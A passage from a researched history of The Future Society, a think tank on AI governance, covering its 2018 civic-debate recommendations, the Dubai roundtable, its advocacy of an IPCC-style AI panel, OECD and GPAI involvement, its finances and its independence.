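TFS was more cautious about binding law. It suggested that governments "explore the need" for treaties, with ways to implement and oversee them, on the collection and flow of data; the testing, liability and use of autonomous drones; and lethal autonomous weapons. This division between standards and treaties makes sense because companies often follow technical standards voluntarily so that their products work together, but an army has no such reason to give up a weapon that its rivals might keep.

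TFS also wanted policymaking to draw on many professions, including artists from the film industry, who "offer valuable insights and influence over citizens". It planned to work with scriptwriters and producers on "sharper and more balanced depictions of AI". This makes some sense, because voters who picture AI as a film robot may press politicians about the wrong dangers. But informing film-makers is different from using them to influence the public, and TFS did not explain who would decide which depictions were balanced.

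#### Data

To make data more representative and secure, TFS proposed a global data exchange, an independent and regulated market where people and organisations could trade data. The exchange would give smaller developers some of the data that a few large companies held. Miailhe and Hodes had worried about this concentration in 2017. TFS also recommended building systems that detect and correct their own bias, and educating citizens about AI, partly so that more of them would contribute data.

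Blockchain would secure the data from its source. TFS also thought that "smart contracts", programs that carry out an agreement automatically, might help govern AI development. It admitted that these uses were mostly at an early stage and might face technical problems.

A blockchain can show that nobody has altered a record since it was entered, but not that the record was accurate or that the people in a dataset resemble the population. Permanent records also conflict with privacy. European law had given people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, which is difficult on a ledger that nobody can alter. The debate ran through the winter of 2017, when the price of bitcoin peaked and people were proposing blockchain for a wide range of uses, which may explain why blockchain got its own insight.

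#### Unemployment

TFS proposed a detailed cash-flow model to work out which new social safety nets different countries could afford, and over what period. Miailhe's earlier article on automation had discussed a universal basic income without settling whether it was feasible, a gap the model would have filled. Under TFS's proposal, employers, unions, workers and governments would jointly fund lifelong training, and schools would teach people to keep learning, since nobody could predict which jobs would last. TFS also wanted to promote local community service as a complement to paid employment and to change how the public thinks about work. The summary doesn't include the taxes on capital that Miailhe had wanted to use to pay for retraining, so it doesn't specify how governments would fund their share.

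The four groups give little space to participants' fears of losing control of AI. A treaty on autonomous weapons would address part of the problem, but the recommendations, like the 2017 articles, include no safeguards for highly capable general systems.

### What the results can support

Participants were self-selected, so the results are not a poll of world opinion. TFS recruited largely among people with an existing professional interest in AI. The IEEE advertised the debate's opening to engineers, and Miailhe's slides for SCOR began with the platform's web address. TFS gives no breakdown of participants by country, language, age or occupation, so it is unclear whether the Chinese and Russian versions attracted hundreds of people or a handful.

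More participants alone wouldn't have solved this. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) covers a survey of 2,000 Americans, slightly fewer people than joined the debate. A random sample of that size estimates a national percentage to within about two points, but a self-selected group has no such margin of error because nobody knows how it differs from everyone else. In the spring of 2018, the Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce (RSA), a British charity, combined a survey with public deliberation. According to the RSA's *Public services need citizen engagement on AI*, it commissioned a weighted, representative survey of 2,074 British adults, which could measure how common a view was, and a group of citizens deliberated and decided on recommendations.

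Escoubes would probably reply that TFS was not trying to run a poll. He distinguished participatory democracy, which depends on the number of people involved, from deliberative democracy, which aims at the quality of ideas. He argued that citizens are experts on their own lives and can therefore offer policymakers something specialists cannot. This is a good defence of holding the debate. A survey with fixed answers would not have produced the suggestion about doctors, and an argument can be sound even if only one person makes it. Escoubes also conceded that it is hard to recruit a wide range of people, and that many need some education on the subject before they can contribute usefully.

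More broadly, TFS argued that the course of AI was not "destiny or chance" and that citizens should help to decide it along with governments, companies and academics. The need for their involvement persisted in 2024, when Tim Davies and co-authors observed in a report that few of the many sets of AI principles had come from "truly global and inclusive dialogue". The Berkman Klein Center's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the report.

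But if the aim was good ideas rather than a representative count, readers need to see how the organisers chose among the ideas, and this is the debate's weakest point. TFS writes that it "curated" the insights and that "the debate community" put forward the recommendations. The executive summary doesn't link any recommendation to a proposal or a vote, or describe what the organisers rejected. Bergstrom's article, which seems to draw on the longer report, doesn't explain the selection either. Several recommendations match projects TFS was already pursuing. The participants could have persuaded TFS, TFS could have persuaded them, or the staff who wrote the synthesis could have picked out ideas they already favoured.

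Nobody outside the project seems to have assessed its method. Bergstrom was favourable and did not discuss how TFS had recruited people or weighed their views. Her magazine also published the TFS leaders' account of their US–China meeting. Bluenove, which sold the platform, presents the debate as an example of its work.

TFS also had no promise of a response from any government. Even an official consultation may have little effect. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares consultations by the United States, Colombia and Australia, is subtitled *Policymakers are not really listening to Citizen Concerns about AI*. TFS promised to take its community's views to governments itself, through research, advice and meetings.

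TFS also kept the format, presenting a successor, the AI Civic Forum, at the 2019 Paris Peace Forum. The Peace Forum's organisers had selected 116 projects from more than 800 applications, according to IEU Monitoring. For France's 2025 AI summit, TFS and its partners, again including CNNum, consulted more than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts, according to The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite*. TFS led the expert consultation.

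## Work with governments and international bodies, 2018

TFS began working directly with a government while the Global Civic Debate was still open. On 10 February 2018 it helped run the first Global Governance of AI Roundtable (GGAR), a day-long meeting at the World Government Summit in Dubai. Omar Al Olama, Minister of State for AI of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), hosted the meeting. He had become the world's first minister for AI in 2017, according to IMD, a Swiss business school. Later in the year, TFS argued for an intergovernmental panel on AI, and Miailhe joined the expert group that prepared the OECD's AI principles.

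### The Dubai roundtable

The participants came from over 20 countries and included scientists, regulators, investors and people from international organisations, according to the TFS press release *UAE Hosts World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI* (2018). Futurism, a technology news site whose staff attended, named IBM, Facebook, Amazon and the United Nations among those present. Participants discussed how to use AI in transport, health care, energy, finance and law. Nicolas Economou, who led TFS's programme on science and law, chaired the committee on law.

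Futurism gives the fullest account of the discussion, though it doesn't name the speakers. They agreed that governments were moving too slowly. One thought that other countries should appoint an AI minister, as the UAE had. Others asked why AI deserved a minister more than DNA did, and preferred smaller measures. Some wanted governments to pay for innovation, but others feared that this would weaken public oversight. Open access to AI would put developers on a more equal footing, but it would also help people who wanted to misuse the technology. The group compromised by agreeing that governments should fund only certain tasks and open up only certain things, which left open who would choose. Futurism's own answer was an AI minister, the idea the speakers had already disagreed about.

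Accounts of TFS's part in the meeting differ, even among TFS's own documents. One of these is *Maturing efficient processes for global governance of AI* (2018), a workshop proposal that TFS submitted later that year to the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy. The proposal is on the forum's website.

| Account | TFS's part | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| TFS press release, February 2018 | "Invited to contribute" to the organisation and deliberations | Almost 100 |
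| Futurism, on the day | Organised the meeting together with Al Olama | More than 50 |
| TFS workshop proposal, 2018 | "Led the organisation" of a meeting that Al Olama had commissioned | Over 100 |
| TFS summary of the civic debate, September 2018 | Developing the roundtable "in partnership with" the UAE government | Not given |

These versions can be reconciled. The press release starts modestly but later describes "the UAE and The AI Initiative" as organising the roundtable, much as Futurism does. TFS had good reason to credit its host in a public announcement and to claim more when applying for a place at a UN forum. Al Olama probably supplied the authority, the venue and the most important invitations, while TFS did much of the practical work. Attendance was probably between 90 and 100, since The Future Society's later web page *International AI Governance* gives more than 90. Futurism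 may have counted only the leading experts.

According to the workshop proposal, the roundtable produced a "highly visible" report and an action plan for a continuing global platform on AI governance, which TFS delivered to Al Olama. Futurism called the meeting "secretive". None of these accounts describes what the action plan recommended or names a country that followed it, although the press release had described a roadmap for nations around the world to adopt. The clearest result is that the meeting was held again in February 2019, when 250 experts in 14 groups discussed subjects that included the governance of general AI (Havrda, 2019, *Takeaways from the World Government Summit 2019*).

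### A climate panel for AI

Before he went to Dubai, Miailhe was already calling for the IPAI, the expert panel that TFS recommended after the civic debate. In a January talk at the Harvard Global Health Institute, almost certainly in 2018, he compared it to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). He wanted scientists around the world to establish "a series of facts we can use to guide policy" (quoted in Gundersen, *The Rise of AI and the Need for Global Governance*). In December 2018 he made the case at more length in a United Nations University article in *AI & Global Governance* (Miailhe, 2018).

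Scientists volunteer to review published studies for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. They summarise what the studies establish and state how certain each finding is. Governments then approve the summary line by line. This is slow, but it means those governments can't easily dismiss the report afterwards.

The IPAI's experts would likewise assess how fast AI was developing, what was driving it and how it was affecting societies, and set benchmarks for progress. Governments would negotiate any laws or treaties themselves. Miailhe cited the 2015 Paris Agreement, which built on the IPCC's work, as a precedent. He also distinguished the IPAI from the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, which was smaller and had a much narrower mandate.

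Miailhe started with facts because he didn't expect countries to agree on how much risk to accept. In a 2017 survey by the accounting firm PwC, people in Nigeria, Turkey and South Africa were about twice as willing as people in Britain, Germany and Belgium to let an AI robot perform major surgery on them. He attributed such differences partly to values and partly to how urgently people needed basic services. Like the participants in the civic debate, he warned of a race to lower ethical standards, in which stricter countries might fall behind in the short term.

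Miailhe thought the IPCC had mostly succeeded, but he listed criticisms that its statements of certainty could be imprecise and depended partly on value judgements, and that it had paid too little attention to political and cultural differences. An IPAI would need to be more open and give civil society a larger part. It would also have to examine "grey literature" (work outside peer-reviewed journals) more carefully, because writing on AI included a good deal of fear-mongering.

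He gives the point about grey literature less space than it deserves. Climate scientists work mostly in public institutions and publish their data, but much of the evidence about the most capable AI systems comes from the companies that build them, often in reports that no journal has reviewed. A panel that ignored those reports would miss much of what it was supposed to assess, but relying on them would mean trusting the companies' word. The article doesn't discuss how the panel could obtain evidence that companies preferred to keep private. It also doesn't settle who would choose and pay the experts, or whether governments would approve the text. The IPCC also takes several years over each full assessment, and an AI panel on the same schedule would describe systems that people had stopped using.

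### Macron's proposal

President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed an IPAI in March 2018, when he launched the French AI strategy. Miailhe had given his talk at Harvard about two months earlier, so he didn't get the idea from Macron's speech. Macron could have got the idea from Miailhe, since TFS had contacts in the French state: two French public bodies were partners in the Global Civic Debate. But the IPCC was the best-known example of scientists advising governments on a global problem, and several people could easily have thought of copying it independently.

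TFS didn't claim the idea as its own. Miailhe credited Macron with the proposal in his December article. In the September summary of the civic debate, TFS offered "our support" for an IPAI but called the AI4SDGs Center "our proposal". Economou, who had reason to give TFS credit, listed Macron's plan and TFS as separate efforts in a talk that Diplomatic Courier summarised in May 2018.

### The AI4SDGs Center

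The AI4SDGs Center was to be the practical counterpart of the panel. It would test AI projects for the Sustainable Development Goals and help the successful ones grow. Each project would also try out a way of governing AI ethically. For example, a hospital could test a diagnostic program along with rules on who may see patients' data.

TFS gave no budget, location or opening date for the centre. It probably never opened, since TFS's list of its past international work doesn't include it. Work on the subject continued with *AI for Sustainable Development Goals* (Miailhe, Hodes and colleagues, 2019), which examined particular uses of AI that could help or hinder the goals, and the barriers that communities would have to overcome to use AI.

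### From the IPAI to the UN panel

Canada and France announced plans for the panel in early December 2018. By the time it started work in June 2020, it had become the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) and was less like the IPCC. Its experts formed working groups and ran projects, for instance on using AI to respond to pandemics. In that respect, it resembled the AI4SDGs Center as much as the panel Miailhe had described.

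According to its web page, TFS supported GPAI's working groups on responsible AI and on pandemic response. Miailhe represented civil society on the steering committee and co-led a committee on climate and biodiversity, according to his OECD speaker page. GPAI and the OECD's own work on AI have since combined under the GPAI name, as the OECD explains on *AI Risk & Accountability*, a page of its AI policy site.

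The idea of an IPCC for AI came back in October 2023 with better-known backers. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) suggested a body to assess the scientific evidence on AI safety. The seven co-authors included former Google head Eric Schmidt, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and political scientist Ian Bremmer. According to The World's *UN might soon have an intergovernmental panel on AI to help govern* (2024), Bremmer then wrote a proposal for a UN panel on behalf of the secretary-general's AI advisory board, and most of the General Assembly supported it.

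The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, and the panel's role is scientific, not regulatory, according to UN News (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel, which published its preliminary report in 2026, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. In the report, the panel calls for stronger independent evaluation, partly because AI companies carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Miailhe's panel had the same difficulty with the grey literature.

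The UN panel came closer than anything else that followed to what Miailhe asked for in January 2018, which makes him an early advocate of the idea but not necessarily its source. TFS says on its website that it sent recommendations to two UN initiatives on AI governance and that an earlier General Assembly resolution on AI reflected its feedback. Many organisations give this kind of advice on drafts. There is evidence that TFS had similar ideas and regular contact with officials, but not that it caused governments to create either GPAI or the UN panel.

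### The OECD expert group

Miailhe's seat on AIGO, the OECD's AI expert group, brought TFS closest to an agreement that governments adopted. The OECD formed the group in 2018 to work out principles for AI. According to Clarke's article *AI society* in the OECD's magazine, the group's discussions inspired the OECD Principles on AI, which all member countries and several others adopted on 22 May 2019. Clarke describes them as the first international standard on AI. The principles are a form of soft governance and cover values such as transparency, accountability and human rights.

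The OECD's *List of participants in the OECD Expert Group on AI (AIGO)* names 55 members, most of them from governments. It lists Miailhe as one of 13 invited experts, along with Jack Clark of OpenAI and Verity Harding of DeepMind, and gives his affiliation as "AI Initiative (civil society)". Membership gave him a chance to comment before governments had settled the text.

How much Miailhe contributed is unknown. The list doesn't attribute any passage or idea to a member, and it names other people as moderators of the subgroups on the definition of AI and the life cycle of AI systems. His speaker's page says only that the group developed the principles. With 55 members and outside contributors, a single invited expert is unlikely to have had a large effect.

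### TFS at the end of 2018

TFS was becoming a professional organisation. In April 2018 it advertised for a research associate to plan its research, gather data and write articles and reports, according to AAI Foresight's newsletter for futurists, *Governing AI's Future, Honoring Young Futurists, and Futurism as a Career* (2018). Arohi Jain, who had worked on the civic debate, helped organise the workshop proposal, and Alex Kotran handled the press in Dubai. It is unclear how many staff TFS had, but it spent about $232,000 in 2018, which would have paid for only a few people after travel and events.

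The Future Society first reported fees for services in 2018, when they made up about 42% of its income. In 2019 they rose to $313,199, two-thirds of its total revenue of $469,326, according to the tax data on InfluenceWatch. It still spent $42,000 more than it took in that year and ended 2019 owing more than it owned.

The summaries of the tax returns don't name the clients or donors of 2018. The UAE is a likely source of some of the fees, since TFS described the roundtable as a commission, but commissions can be unpaid. Other partners may have covered the costs of their own events. FoundersX Ventures, an investment firm, co-hosted the meeting of American and Chinese technology leaders that June.

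By then, TFS's work centred on AI. The February press release described its field as emerging technologies, "especially artificial intelligence". Three months later, Diplomatic Courier's summary of Economou's talk overstated this focus by describing TFS as "exclusively" concerned with the governance of AI. A mission statement on Idealist from about 2019 still mentioned "other emerging technologies", though it put AI first and the only event it named was the Dubai roundtable.

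### Independence

A think tank that advises a government and relies on it to host an important event has a reason not to criticise it. TFS had ties to the UAE beyond the roundtable. Cyrus Hodes, who co-founded the AI Initiative with Miailhe, became an adviser to Al Olama and was the UAE's member of the OECD group. Miailhe held a civil society seat in the same group, representing the AI Initiative. The UAE's AI ministry hosted one of the group's meetings, and Miailhe taught at a school of government in Dubai.

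In its workshop proposal for the Internet Governance Forum, TFS similarly presented its five speakers as a diverse group that included national government, but the only speaker it listed under "Government" was Hodes.

None of this shows that TFS changed its advice to please the UAE. An AI minister hosted the Dubai meeting, and participants there openly questioned whether countries needed AI ministers. An adviser without access to officials has little effect, and the UAE was unusually willing to listen in 2018. Still, the press release praised the UAE's "visionary leadership", and its list of subjects left out policing and surveillance, probably the most sensitive topics for a host government.

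TFS doesn't seem to have answered this concern directly. The closest thing to a reply is on the website of EY, one of its partners, which calls TFS "independent yet connected to all relevant stakeholders". That fairly describes what TFS wanted to be, but those connections caused the concern. TFS could have answered it better by publishing the action plan and saying who paid for the roundtable.

### Later leadership

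TFS was still active in 2026. Its executive director is Nicolas Moës, an economist who worked on the drafting of the European Union's AI Act, according to the World Economic Forum. Its current priorities include international "red lines" for AI and shared systems for reporting AI incidents. It now lists loss of human control, which its founders had set aside in 2017, among the dangers. Miailhe, now at PRISM Eval, the start-up he co-founded, still advises several international bodies, including the OECD and the UN, according to his OECD biography.
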